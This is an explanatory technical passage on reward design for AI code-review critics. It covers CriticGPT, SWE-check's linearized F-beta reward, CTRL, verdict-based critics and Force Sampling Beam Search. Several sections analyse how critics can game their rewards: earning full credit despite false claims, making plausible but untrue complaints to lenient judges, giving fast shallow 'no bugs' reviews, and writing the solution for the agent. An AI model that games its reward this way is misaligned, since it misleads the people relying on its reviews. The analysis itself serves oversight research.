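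For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a reward model and an assistant on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with a training duration and settings more similar to CriticGPT's. They call the result "ChatGPT (less training)". To make the comparison fair on the project's main measure, they chose the checkpoint from its training run that caught the most inserted bugs on validation data.

CriticGPT, again without search, had higher precision and recall than this baseline on detected bugs. This is good evidence that the critique data helped, and not only with inserted bugs. The production ChatGPT also outperformed the baseline on both kinds of bug, so more ordinary training improves a critic too. Scale therefore at least partly explains why CriticGPT was less comprehensive than the production model.

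Extrapolating from smaller models, the researchers also estimated that without the critique data, ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. They call this extrapolation naive, and the figure is probably lower for natural bugs because CriticGPT trained on inserted ones.

The "less training" comparison doesn't isolate the value of human rankings, because CriticGPT's reward model learned from different comparisons than the baseline's and, unlike the baseline, CriticGPT spent the whole PPO stage writing critiques. Another experiment gives some idea of what PPO contributed. Without training ChatGPT further, the researchers used the critique reward model to search among its critiques. This made the critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's. None of the reported comparisons includes a critic that only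 imitated the contractors' gold critiques, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning from rankings.

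## Rewarding a critic for matching known bugs

When the bugs in a piece of code are already known, a training system can compare a critic's reports with them, so nobody has to rank critiques. Cognition trained SWE-check this way with Applied Compute, a company that builds specialised models for other firms. SWE-check reads a diff (the lines a change adds to or removes from a codebase) and lists the bugs the change probably introduced, each with a description and a proposed fix. The known bugs used in training come from project histories, such as a deadlock in block/goose.

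### A copy of the product to train in

Developers run SWE-check in the Windsurf editor, where Cognition offers it free as Quick Review. Cognition first tried using existing models. According to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), only Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough, but it was too slow and expensive to run on demand. The two companies therefore used reinforcement learning to train an open-source model specifically to detect bugs.

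A bug can span several files. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a new configuration flag silently switches some output values from timestamps to fractions. Each changed file makes sense by itself, so a reader can see the bug only by following the values through three files. SWE-check therefore has to search the repository. It trains in a sandbox with copies of Windsurf's tools, using code from public repositories, not from Windsurf's customers.

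Some false alarms were caused by the model's limited tools rather than the reward. One version kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it couldn't do this efficiently. The team added tools to both Windsurf and the sandbox for finding definitions and references, then retrained the model.

### From a list of bugs to a score

After each attempt, the training system scores the reported bugs. A language model first checks that every report describes a single issue. If any report describes more than one, the whole attempt scores 0. The system then checks which reports match a known bug and calculates precision *P* and recall *R*, counting every unmatched report as a false alarm. If there are two known bugs and the critic submits three reports, only one of which matches a known bug, *P* is 1/3 and *R* is 1/2.

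Special rules cover empty lists:

| Known bugs | Reported bugs | *P* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 1 |
| none | one or more | 0 | 0 |
| one or more | none | 0 | 0 |

So the critic earns full marks for leaving a clean diff alone.

The rule about lumped reports is harsh, since one bad report cancels the credit for several good ones. But without it, a critic could combine several guesses in one report and get full credit if any was right. A critic might also report the same bug twice in different words, and Feng and colleagues don't mention a rule for that. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, prevents double credit by pairing each comment with at most one known issue, and each issue with at most one comment.

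The reward depends on accurate matching. Feng and colleagues mention a language-model judge only for the first check, but comparing free-text descriptions presumably requires one too. Such judges can be very accurate. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix another. In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, its precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6%. Its input included code snippets and line numbers as well as descriptions.

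### One number for many diffs

F-beta is a version of the F1 score with an adjustable balance. The parameter β sets how many times as important recall is as precision, and β = 1 gives F1 itself:

```
F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)
```

Cognition scores a critic on many diffs by averaging *P* and *R* separately across the diffs and putting the two averages into this formula. Pooling all the reports and known bugs into one count instead would have let diffs with many bugs dominate the result.

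The obvious reward for a single attempt would be the F-beta of that diff. However, the average of these scores is not the F-beta of the averages. Here are two invented diffs with β = 0.5:

| | Known bugs | Reports | Matches | *P* | *R* | F-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Diff B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Average | | | | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.460 |

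The average F-beta is 0.460, but applying the formula to the average *P* and *R* gives 0.625. Pooling the counts gives 0.4, since there are two matches among five reports and five known bugs.

In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) analysed the same discrepancy for F1 scores averaged over classes. They proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average F1 and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. The two methods can also rank systems differently. They recommend averaging the individual scores, because the F1 of the averages, which Cognition chose, overrates systems with lopsided errors. In the table, the critic reports too little on one diff and too much on the other, and neither fault shows in the averages.

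Rewarding each attempt with its own F-score is workable, and Cognition had already done something close to it. In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find relevant code for a coding agent, rewarding it with an average of weighted F1 scores for files and lines. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a similar search model whose reward directly includes F-beta with β = 0.5.

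### Reward linearization

For SWE-check, Cognition wanted to raise the F-beta of the averages, which exists only for a whole set of diffs, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. Feng and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call reward linearization, which replaces the curved F-beta formula with a flat approximation around the starting point. If *P*₀ and *R*₀ are the averages before training, then close to them:

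```
F_β ≈ F₀ + x · (P − P₀) + y · (R − R₀)
```

Here *F*₀ is the starting F-beta, and *x* and *y* are the rates at which F-beta rises with precision and with recall. Differentiating the formula gives:

```
x = (1 + β²) · R₀² / (β² · P₀ + R₀)²
y = (1 + β²) · β² · P₀² / (β² · P₀ + R₀)²

x / y = (R₀ / (β · P₀))²
```

The approximation is a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If each attempt earns `x · P + y · R`, raising the average reward therefore raises the approximate F-beta. The constant terms are the same for every attempt, so they can go, and dividing by *y* changes only the scale. That leaves `(x / y) · P + R`. The reward Cognition used was:

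```
reward = P/2 + R
```

The reward gives recall twice the weight of precision, even though β = 0.5 is supposed to favour precision, because recall started so low that improving it was the quicker way to raise the score. Neither company has published *P*₀ and *R*₀, but their ratio can be calculated from the weights, though Cognition didn't report this figure itself. If `x / y` is 1/2 and β is 0.5, then `(R₀ / P₀)²` is 1/8, so the starting recall was about 0.35 times the precision. For example, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.21 give an F-beta of 0.44. Ten more points of recall raise it to 0.51, while ten more points of precision raise it only to 0.48.

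The approximation becomes less accurate as the critic moves away from its starting point. If recall doubled and precision stayed the same, the correct weight on precision would rise from 1/2 to 2. Feng and colleagues kept the weights fixed because the slopes did not change drastically during their runs. They suggest recalculating the weights if the slopes do change drastically. The ratio of recall to precision therefore probably didn't change much in training.

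### When a report pays off

The reward implies how sure a critic should be before it reports something. Suppose that a diff is either clean or has one known bug, which the critic suspects with probability *q*. A correct answer earns 1/2 + 1 = 1.5:

| | The bug is real | The diff is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Report the bug | 1.5 | 0 |
| Report nothing | 0 | 1.5 |

Reporting earns 1.5*q* on average and silence earns 1.5(1 − *q*), so reporting pays if *q* is above 1/2.

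Now suppose that the critic is certain of one bug and suspects a second:

| | The second bug is real | The second bug is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Report both | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Report only the certain one | 1 | 1.5 |

The second report adds 0.5 to the reward if it is right and subtracts 0.25 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward when its probability of being right is above 1/3. The threshold would be the same if the critic were already certain of five bugs.

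Early versions of SWE-check used β = 1. When Cognition's staff tried them, they got many false alarms, often on harmless diffs, and Cognition switched to 0.5 to put more emphasis on precision. From the same starting point, β = 1 would have led to a reward of *P*/8 + *R*, so the switch quadrupled the weight on precision. It changes one threshold and not the other:

| Reward | A lone suspicion pays above | A second suspicion pays above |
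|---|---|---|
| *P*/8 + *R* (β = 1, same starting point) | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| *P*/2 + *R* (the published reward) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| F-beta of each diff, with β = 0.5 | 1/2 | 8/11 |

With β = 1, reporting a second suspected bug raised the expected reward even when the suspicion was probably wrong, so many false alarms are roughly what one would expect. The published reward is stricter, but still far more lenient than computing F-beta separately for each diff would have been. The averaging method matters at least as much here as the value of β.

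None of these options affects the threshold for reporting a lone suspicion. A lone report is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so *P* and *R* are equal and their weights make no difference. If the early versions used the same rules for empty lists, changing β should have had little direct effect on false alarms on clean diffs. Feng and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates from before and after the change.

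The share of clean diffs in the training data could well matter more. The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the diff is clean if the suspicion is wrong. But if nine in ten training diffs have one known bug, a critic with no other clue gets an average reward of only 0.15 for staying silent, and reporting a suspicion has a higher expected reward if it is more than 1/10 likely to be right. A critic trained on such a mixture would learn to report bugs in nearly every diff. Feng and colleagues allow for diffs without known bugs but don't say how many they used.

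### Adding a penalty for slowness

Most of SWE-check's training used only this reward. A much shorter second phase subtracted a penalty for slowness, estimated from the number of tokens the model wrote and turns in which it used tools.

To decide how much a delay should cost, the team looked at how soon people did something else after starting an early internal version. Applied Compute gives the counts, from which the last column follows:

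| Time until the next event | Uses | Share that had moved on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 137 | 25% |
| 1–5 seconds | 128 | 49% |
| 6–10 seconds | 56 | 60% |
| 11–20 seconds | 78 | 74% |
| 21–30 seconds | 39 | 81% |
| 31–60 seconds | 38 | 88% |
| 61–120 seconds | 35 | 95% |
| over 120 seconds | 27 | 100% |

The penalty follows this curve, rescaled to run from 0 for an instant answer to 1 for the slowest ones. Ten extra seconds therefore add much more to the penalty at the start than after a minute. The data are a rough measure of patience, because the people who moved on at 0 seconds can hardly have found the answer too slow. They may just have kept working while SWE-check ran.

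In the second phase, the model learned to write fewer redundant tokens and to make more of its tool calls in parallel. At first it became faster with little loss of quality, but later quality fell more noticeably. The team could stop at whichever balance of speed and quality suited the product.

Feng and colleagues also tried using both parts of the reward from the start, but this produced a worse model that tended to give extremely fast, shallow reviews and miss real bugs. The rules for empty lists may have contributed, because a critic that immediately answers "no bugs" gets full marks on every clean diff and almost no time penalty.

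### Real bugs that are missing from the list

The reward's main weakness is that it treats a real bug as a false alarm if nobody has recorded it. If the list of known bugs for a diff is empty, reporting such a bug reduces the reward from 1.5 to 0. If the list contains one bug and the critic reports that too, the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

The thresholds of 1/2 and 1/3 are therefore probabilities that a bug is both real and listed. If the lists contain only 60% of real bugs, the critic needs to be 83% confident that a lone bug is real before reporting it increases the expected reward. If the lists contain less than half of real bugs, the expected reward is higher when the critic doesn't report the bug, even if it is certain the bug is real.

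Bug lists from project history can be that incomplete. Paina and colleagues took 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the rate of fixes, they estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs within five to ten years. A critic that reported exactly the bugs in that estimate would have a measured precision of only 26–47% against the list of 2,457.

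They then had ten general models search the repositories. No model's precision against the list exceeded 8.1%. But when a panel of other models checked samples of the findings, it confirmed 84% of the unlisted ones as real bugs. The panel had instructions to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, and it agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings that neither considered inconclusive. A reward for matching the list would have punished most of these reports. SWE-check's lists may be more complete, because each covers a single change instead of a whole repository, but neither company has published an estimate of how complete they are.

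Punishing some of these reports may still be reasonable. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing branches for supported inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A critic trained to match the list of known bugs would probably learn to look for the kinds that maintainers fix, and its users might prefer that. But the reward would also penalize it for finding a serious bug that nobody had noticed yet.

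More thorough lists would help, but it is hard to know when one is complete. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) describes 50 pull requests that went through several independent rounds of curation. Each round found real issues that the previous one had missed, and the process showed no sign of converging. According to the paper, errors in the benchmark also become errors in the reward when developers use code review to train models that write code.

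Another option is to stop counting unlisted reports as wrong. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), an evaluation of code review agents, measures how many known findings the agents recover but not their precision, because an unmatched comment may be valid. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but training a critic on recall alone would not discourage it from listing every suspicion. *Sphinx* (2026) similarly rewards a model in training for covering the items on a checklist, but reduces the reward for long reviews to discourage padding. The length penalty still doesn't distinguish false claims from real bugs missing from the checklist.

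Some benchmarks instead classify the comments that match no known bug. *SWE-PRBench* has a separate category for comments that are correct but unlisted, and doesn't count them as hallucinations. A reward could leave such comments out of its precision calculation, but the judge would then have to recognise false claims that sound sensible. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has a similar category, but its instructions reserve the "noise" label for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful. A critic trained against such a lenient judge could learn to make plausible claims whether or not they were true. Requiring a demonstration of each bug, as Paina and colleagues did, seems a better basis for a reward, although the judge would have to investigate every unmatched report in every training attempt.

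Developers' reactions to a critic's reports offer a signal that doesn't require a list of known bugs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tracks the share of bugs reported by its Bugbot reviewer that developers resolve before merging the code. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that this share was 52% at launch in July 2025 and had recently reached nearly 80%. Zhao treats unresolved reports as false positives, but a developer in a hurry may ignore a real bug.

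*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) rewards a critic for demonstrating a bug rather than matching a known one. The model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or gives an input on which it fails, such as `[0, 10]` for the price-averaging function that drops free items. The training system runs the function and a correct reference version on that input, and accepts the claim if the function returns a different value, crashes or times out. Half of the training programs are correct, so that the model doesn't learn to call everything buggy.

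This scheme also makes it easy to set how confident the critic should be before it reports a bug. A verdict of "correct" always receives a reward of 0.3, even if the program has a bug. A valid counterexample receives a chosen reward *r*, and an invalid one receives nothing. If *r* is 1, a counterexample has a higher expected reward than a "correct" verdict when it has more than a 30% chance of being valid. If *r* is 0.5, that chance must be more than 60%.

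However, the method needs a correct version of the program. For bugs from project history, the obvious candidate is the code after the fix, but it differs from the original only where somebody has already found a bug. An unlisted bug is usually in both versions, so both give the same wrong result, and the training system would reject a valid counterexample.

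## Rewarding a critic by whether its feedback leads to working code

A training system can reward a critic according to whether its critique leads to working code. Another model reads the critique and revises the code, and the critic earns a reward if the revised code passes its tests. Rewards based on human rankings or lists of known bugs depend instead on what the critique contains. With this method, nobody has to rank critiques or know where the bug is, but every training problem needs tests.

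Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a critic called CTRL. Other researchers have since rewarded critics for predicting whether code will pass its tests, or for writing a test.

### How CTRL trains its critic

CTRL uses two models, a critic and a generator that writes and revises the code. Both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, but only the critic is trained. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a final judgement of "correct" or "incorrect". The critic is instructed not to provide the solution directly.

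An untrained critic rarely writes anything that leads to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce. The first stage is therefore supervised fine-tuning. The researchers run each solution on its tests and give the model a hint that depends on the result:

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | The solution is correct, so brief praise is enough |
| All tests fail | The solution is entirely wrong, so recommend a fresh start |
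| Some tests pass | A failing input, with the expected and actual output |
| The code crashes | The code and the error message |

For the price-averaging function that drops free items, the hint might be that `[0, 10]` should give 5 but gives 10. The model uses the hint to write a critique that doesn't mention it. The researchers then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic on the critiques, so it learns to write similar feedback from the problem and the code alone.

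The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes eight critiques of the same solution, and the generator makes one revision in response to each. A critique earns 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each reward with the others in the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

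If two of the eight revisions pass, their critiques get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely. As with the self-play repairs, a group whose attempts all pass or all fail provides no signal. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which OpenAI used for CriticGPT, but PPO relies on a network's predictions of reward, which were unstable.

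### Pass rates before and after

The training problems came from programming competitions. For evaluation, the researchers used CodeContests (hard competition problems), LiveCodeBench (recent ones) and MBPP+ (basic Python tasks). They also replaced the generator with GPT-4o, a stronger model that the critic had not trained with. These are the percentages of programs that passed:

| Generator and benchmark | No critique | Untrained critic, one round | CTRL, one round | CTRL, five rounds |
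|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 | 16.24 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 | 33.39 |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 | 78.68 |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 | 25.45 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 | 34.11 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 | 77.94 |

The gains are large on CodeContests but small on the other two benchmarks. When GPT-4o wrote the code for LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic helped more than CTRL did. Xie and colleagues present the GPT-4o results as evidence that a weaker critic can assist a stronger model. That seems right for CodeContests, but the benefit is hard to see in the other GPT-4o results.

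Even on CodeContests, most critiques of wrong programs did not lead to working code. After one round of feedback from the critic trained with reinforcement learning, the Qwen generator had repaired about 5% of its wrong programs and broken about 11% of its correct ones. With a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning, it broke 38% of its correct programs. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from repairing more wrong ones.

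CTRL reached 11.76% in a single round without running any code, the same result the untrained model achieved when it could see the test results while writing its critiques.

### Successful revisions can follow bad critiques

In one of CTRL's published samples, a function is meant to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* 0s or at most *k* 1s. The code correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition, then adds the two counts, so it counts any substring that meets both conditions twice. For the string `10` and *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

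The critique mentions a problem with the overlap between the two conditions, but it also falsely claims that the code fails to consider every possible substring. It then recommends using nested loops to check every substring.

Xie and colleagues don't say whether the revision passed. It easily could have, because a program that checks each substring once has no double counting to fix. The critic would then have earned the full reward despite its false claim. A programmer who believed the critique would have removed two correct counts, when the code only needed to subtract the overlap.

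CTRL's critiques often seem to lead to rewrites. Revised programs scored 0.313 for similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.482 when the untrained model critiqued its own code. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the revised programs ran out of time, up from 10.54% without a critique. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions, but advice to replace a fast method with nested loops would also cause more timeouts.

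A critic can also identify a bug exactly and get no reward because the generator botches the repair. Averaging the reward over many repair attempts reduces this noise, but training still rewards the critic for writing whatever this particular generator responds to best.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

A simpler scheme leaves out the revision and rewards the critic for correctly judging whether the code works. *CRITIQUE-CODER* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a programming problem and a solution, and rewarded it with 1 if its "true" or "false" judgement matched the label and 0 otherwise. The explanation before the judgement did not affect the reward.

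Their aim was to produce a better programmer, not a better critic. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how much of it consisted of judging solutions instead of writing them. The scores are averages over several coding benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on writing code | 45.7 |
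| 20% judging, 80% writing | 47.2 |
| 50% judging, 50% writing | 46.2 |
| Judging only | 44.5 |

So some practice at judging helped, but training on judging alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning and slightly worse than no further training. The benchmarks score code that the model writes, so these results are little evidence of its quality as a critic. In a more relevant experiment, the mixed model wrote ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem, judged each of them 64 times, and submitted the one with the most "true" verdicts, but its score didn't improve.

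The labels can also be wrong. Ruan and colleagues labelled a solution "true" if it passed more than 80% of its tests, to allow for correct programs that run out of time. With 30 tests, a program could fail five and still count as correct. The price-averaging function that drops free items might well be labelled "true" under this rule, and a critic that found the bug and answered "false" would then get no reward.

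*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) applied the same idea to coding agents, which are models that explore a repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. Its critic reads the full record of an attempt and predicts whether the result passes the tests, receiving a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Before this stage, the critic learned from GPT-5.5 how to explain its judgements. GPT-5.5 had compared successful and failed attempts at the same task.

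| Critic | Accuracy | Failed attempts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 0.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% |
| Always predicting success | 66% | 0% |

The last row follows from the test set, in which 66% of the attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned critic was no more accurate than a rule that approves everything, although it did recognise most failures. Reinforcement learning improved the critic overall, but on tasks from one of the three sources, the final critic was right 62% of the time, while approving everything would have been right 68% of the time. Hu and Chong have not yet checked whether the critic's explanations are coherent and grounded in the evidence.

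### Training the coder and critic together

A verdict can also serve as a training signal for the model that writes the code. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coder and a critic on the same programs. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, the tests mark each as a pass or a fail, and the critic estimates each program's chance of passing. The coder's advantage combines both signals:

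```
advantage = A + 0.5 · ρ · S
```

Here *A* is the standardised test result, *S* is the standardised critic score, and *ρ* is the rank correlation between the two within the group. If the critic ranks the programs much as the tests do, its scores can distinguish between programs with the same test result. If its scores are unrelated to the test results, *ρ* is near zero and the coder learns from the tests alone. If all eight programs fail, the test results don't vary and there is nothing to correlate, so the critic presumably can't help with the hardest problems.

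With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average pass rate on six benchmarks was 44.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.3% with the critic. When Cao and He removed the check on agreement and always gave the critic full weight, the rate fell to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on this check, which determined when to ignore the critic. Part of the gain also came from using the critic after training to choose which programs to run and to suggest revisions.

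Besides a verdict, this critic learns to give the type of failure, such as a timeout, an import error or a wrong result. Its answers matched the recorded failure types considerably better than a prompted critic's did, with an F1 score of 64.6 compared with 38.2. But a failure type such as "wrong result" is still much less specific than a description of the bug, such as "this drops free items".

### Small critics that steer larger agents

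A critic can lead to more working code even if its training never rewards that. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to comment every five or ten steps while a larger agent worked. The critics first imitated critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller critic then trained on pairs of its own critiques that a language model had compared for correctness and clarity. Neither stage depended on whether the agent eventually solved the task.

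These are the percentages of tasks that each agent solved on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
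| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The better trained critic improved each agent by between 5.6 and 16.0 points. Some of this gain came from getting agents to submit their work, rather than from insight into the code. Once an agent had used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic was also instructed to favour submitting the work. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted something in only 36.0% of its runs, and even the untrained critic raised this to 70.4%.

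The untrained critic is therefore the fairer baseline, and the trained 4B critic beat it by 4.2 to 18.0 points. The largest gap was for GPT-OSS-120B, which did worse with an untrained critic than with none. Gandhi and colleagues found that when the untrained 8B critic raised an error, it almost always cited inadequate verification and told the agent to run a test script. Such advice can sound sensible but distract the agent from the actual problem.

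Vague advice from a trained critic could still help. Another language model judged a sample of critiques from a critic that had so far been trained only to imitate Claude. It rated 29% as both correct and specific, 53% as pointing in the right direction without enough detail, and 18% as recommending the wrong steps. Critics at this stage of training still improved all six agents.

Another risk is that a critic giving detailed advice may write much of the code itself. Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks with high-level comments from Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.6% with detailed ones. But in 23 of 50 sampled tasks with detailed comments, it had copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critic. A reward for working code would favour this kind of critic. CTRL's instructions tell the critic not to give direct solutions, but its reward has no penalty for doing so.

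### Giving feedback as a test

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written critique with an executable test. (It is unrelated to ExecuCritic.) One agent reads a bug report and writes a test, which must fail on the existing code. A second agent repairs the code, using the test's output as feedback. It can't change the test, so it can't relax the test to suit a bad repair.

In one example from Django, a Python web framework, the code should reject an argument called `real_apps` if it has the wrong type. The first repair checked the type only `if real_apps`, so an empty list, which Python treats as false, skipped the check. The generated test gave the code an empty list and expected an error. After the test failed, the agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`.

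During training, the system also runs each test on the official fix and on up to eight other attempted repairs whose correctness is known. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct repairs that the test accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. The reward is:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the buggy code or fails on the official fix | 0 |
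| It tells the two apart, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with perfect balanced accuracy | 1 |

Requiring a test that separates good repairs from bad ones is stricter than requiring a correct verdict. Training raised the share of tasks for which the agent wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix from 22.2% to 62.2%.

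Whether the tests helped the repair agent depended on their quality. The untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without generated tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test agent, and 64.1% with tests from the trained one. With both agents trained, it solved 72.6%. The trained repair agent solved 68.3% without generated tests, so the feedback accounts for only 4.3 of the 11.4 points gained.

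A good test may also cover too little of the task. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 solved 61.6% of tasks without generated tests, 62.3% with its own tests and 73.4% with feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test, which targets a single behaviour, misses much of what these tasks require. SWE-bench Pro tasks have an average of 14.43 official tests for the requested change, compared with 3.03 on SWE-bench Verified.

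### What a human reader would get

Consider the price-averaging function with `p > 0` once more, and suppose that the tests include a free item. A critic could write any of these invented critiques:

| Critique | Reward for a working revision | Reward for a correct verdict | Use to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "`p > 0` drops free items. Incorrect." | yes, if the repair works | yes | names the bug |
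| "Edge cases look wrong, so start again. Incorrect." | yes, if the rewrite works | yes | little |
| "This crashes on an empty list. Incorrect." | yes, if the rewrite works | yes | sends the reader to the wrong place |

The accurate critique probably has the best chance of producing a successful revision, so CTRL's reward favours it on average, whereas a verdict reward gives all three critiques the same score. If the tests contain no free item, the function passes them despite its bug, and a verdict reward gives credit only to a critic that calls the function correct. A revision reward gives credit for any critique after which the code still passes, whether or not the bug is gone.

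Rewarding a critic this way doesn't account for the reader's time. A generator can act on a false complaint and still produce working code, with little harm done. But a contractor rating ChatGPT's answers would have to investigate the complaint, and might lower the rating of a good answer because of it. The gains from CTRL and the steering critics therefore show that models can use the feedback, but they are weaker evidence that people can.

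A critic's verdict alone is still useful for deciding which attempts to inspect. In SWE-Critix's test set, about 34% of all attempts had failed, compared with 18% of those the critic approved. Someone with limited time could start with the rejected attempts, though 31% of those had passed, and the critic's explanation may not help identify them.

A failing test is stronger evidence, but the reader must still decide whether the test's expected result is what the user wanted, because a wrong expected result can look just as convincing as a right one.

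## Trading missed bugs against false alarms

A critic that makes more comments tends to catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention a particular bug, and also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Models that hallucinated more often also caught more of both the inserted and the detected bugs.

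Contractors recorded only whether a critique had at least one hallucinated bug, so critiques with more comments would do worse on this measure even if every comment were equally reliable. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of describing a hallucinated bug, the chance that a critique contains at least one is 19% with two comments, 34% with four and 52% with seven. In practice, later comments are probably also less reliable, because the critic has already reported the obvious problems.

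Changing the reward shifts this balance, as when Cognition lowered β for SWE-check, but it requires retraining the model. Companies have also found ways to adjust the balance without retraining.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI's method for CriticGPT, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), makes the critic write more comments than it otherwise would and uses the reward model to choose among the results. CriticGPT quotes a passage of code before each comment, so forcing it to open a new quotation forces it to find something else to comment on. The search works like this:

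1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, and sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of the two. If the last paragraph quotes no code (for example, a closing demand to fix everything), remove that too.
4. Add a new opening marker to each and sample four continuations again. Keep the best two and repeat until there have been four rounds.
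5. From all the critiques in all the rounds, choose the one with the highest combined score:

```
combined score = reward score + length modifier × number of comments
```

The number of candidates follows from these steps:

| Round | Critiques to continue | Continuations of each | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (still empty) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
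| Total | | | 28 |

That is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The length modifier affects only the final choice, so changing it requires no new training or samples.

To see what the modifier does, take the first version of the price-averaging function, which skips the first price, counts refunds and crashes on an empty list. Suppose the search has produced two critiques. The short one names the skipped price and the refunds, and the reward model gives it 1.5. The long one also mentions the crash, complains about a variable name and falsely claims that the index runs past the end of the list. It has five comments and a reward score of 0.9. (The critiques and scores are invented.)

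| Length modifier | Short critique (2 comments) | Long critique (5 comments) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | short |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | short |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | tie |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | long |

The order flips at a modifier of 0.2, which is the 0.6 difference in reward score divided by the three extra comments. With a higher modifier, the user learns about the crash but also has to read a nitpick and a false claim. The modifier gives the same bonus for each extra comment, so only the reward model's score distinguishes good comments from bad ones.

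### The curve for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, chosen to match different percentiles of the critique lengths in the search. They ran the same search on ChatGPT, using the reward model trained on critiques:

| Percentile of length | Average comments, CriticGPT | Average comments, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

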